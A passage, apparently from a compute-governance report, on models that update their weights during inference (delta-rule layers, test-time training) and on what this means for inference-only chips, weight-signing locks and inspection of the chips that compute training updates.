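So far, the chips that serve customers have kept the weights fixed between reloads. Some models instead adjust part of themselves while they read.

One kind of layer replaces the growing KV cache with a table of fixed size. Each token supplies a key and a value, and the table should return the value when multiplied by the key. If it returns something else, the layer corrects the table in the same way that a training step corrects a weight. For a table *S*, with a key *k*, a value *v* and a step size *β*, the rule is

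*S* ← *S* − *β*(*Sk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

This update, known as the delta rule, is one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Kimi-Linear and the RWKV-7 models use versions of it. The chip has to multiply an error by a key, both produced at run time, just as it multiplies two run-time matrices to get a weight gradient. But each layer has its own error, so no error has to be passed back through the network. A manufacturer could build a fixed circuit for this rule that would be of little use for training a whole model.

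Test-time training can require much more. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon et al., 2025) describes a 3-billion-weight model that keeps training some of its feed-forward weights on the text it is reading. It benefited from longer texts as much as a model with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) reports training a temporary adapter for each visual puzzle on the few examples that came with it. The 8-billion-weight model solved 53% of a public set of puzzles. Both methods need a backward pass to answer a user.

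In continual learning, a model keeps improving from its work over weeks or months, and this can happen without training on the chips that serve it. A company can collect its agents' attempts at tasks, compute updates on a separate cluster and send the new weights to the serving chips, as in reinforcement learning. The serving chips would need to run a backward pass, or a forward-only substitute, only if they updated the model themselves, for example to give every customer a private adapter.

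If models that train while answering became the best or cheapest to run, several barriers would block ordinary service:

- A chip limited to a fixed forward pass could not run them.
- A lock that allows only signed weights would reject their changes, and a monitor that looks for changed weights would raise an alarm at every conversation.
- Narrow accumulators could lose small updates, as they do in training.
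- A hardwired chip would need rewritable memory for the parts that learn, and its owner could then train those parts for other purposes.

Slow links between pods would do much less harm, because the changes made during a conversation can stay within one pod.

### Control of the chips that compute updates

Even if inference-only chips do most of the computation, an ordinary reinforcement learning run still needs chips that can update the model. At Beam's ratios, between 1,600 and 2,100 of the 10,500 GPUs did the updates. If inspectors controlled every chip that could do them, a country could not use the usual method to improve a model from the attempts its inference-only chips generated, no matter how many of those chips it had.

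The control would have to be tight, because inference-only chips make each remaining training chip more useful. An owner who has only training chips must use most of them for generation. With enough inference-only chips to do the generation, the same training chips could support about five to six times as much reinforcement learning at Beam's ratios. An owner willing to wait could also use a small cluster. INTELLECT-3's updates ran on 128 H200s, and 16 of the same chips would take about eight times as long, or a little over three hours per step, provided the model fitted in their memory. Inference-only chips would help pre-training much less, although they could generate synthetic data for some of its text.

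Evolution strategies could remove the need for separate training chips, at least for fine-tuning. Each generating chip would score its own altered copies of the model, and every chip could then compute the same update from the scores and the random seeds used to alter the copies. The chips would need rewritable weights but no backward pass. The pods would exchange only a few bytes per copy, so even a 1 Mb/s connection could carry the results of thousands of copies per second.
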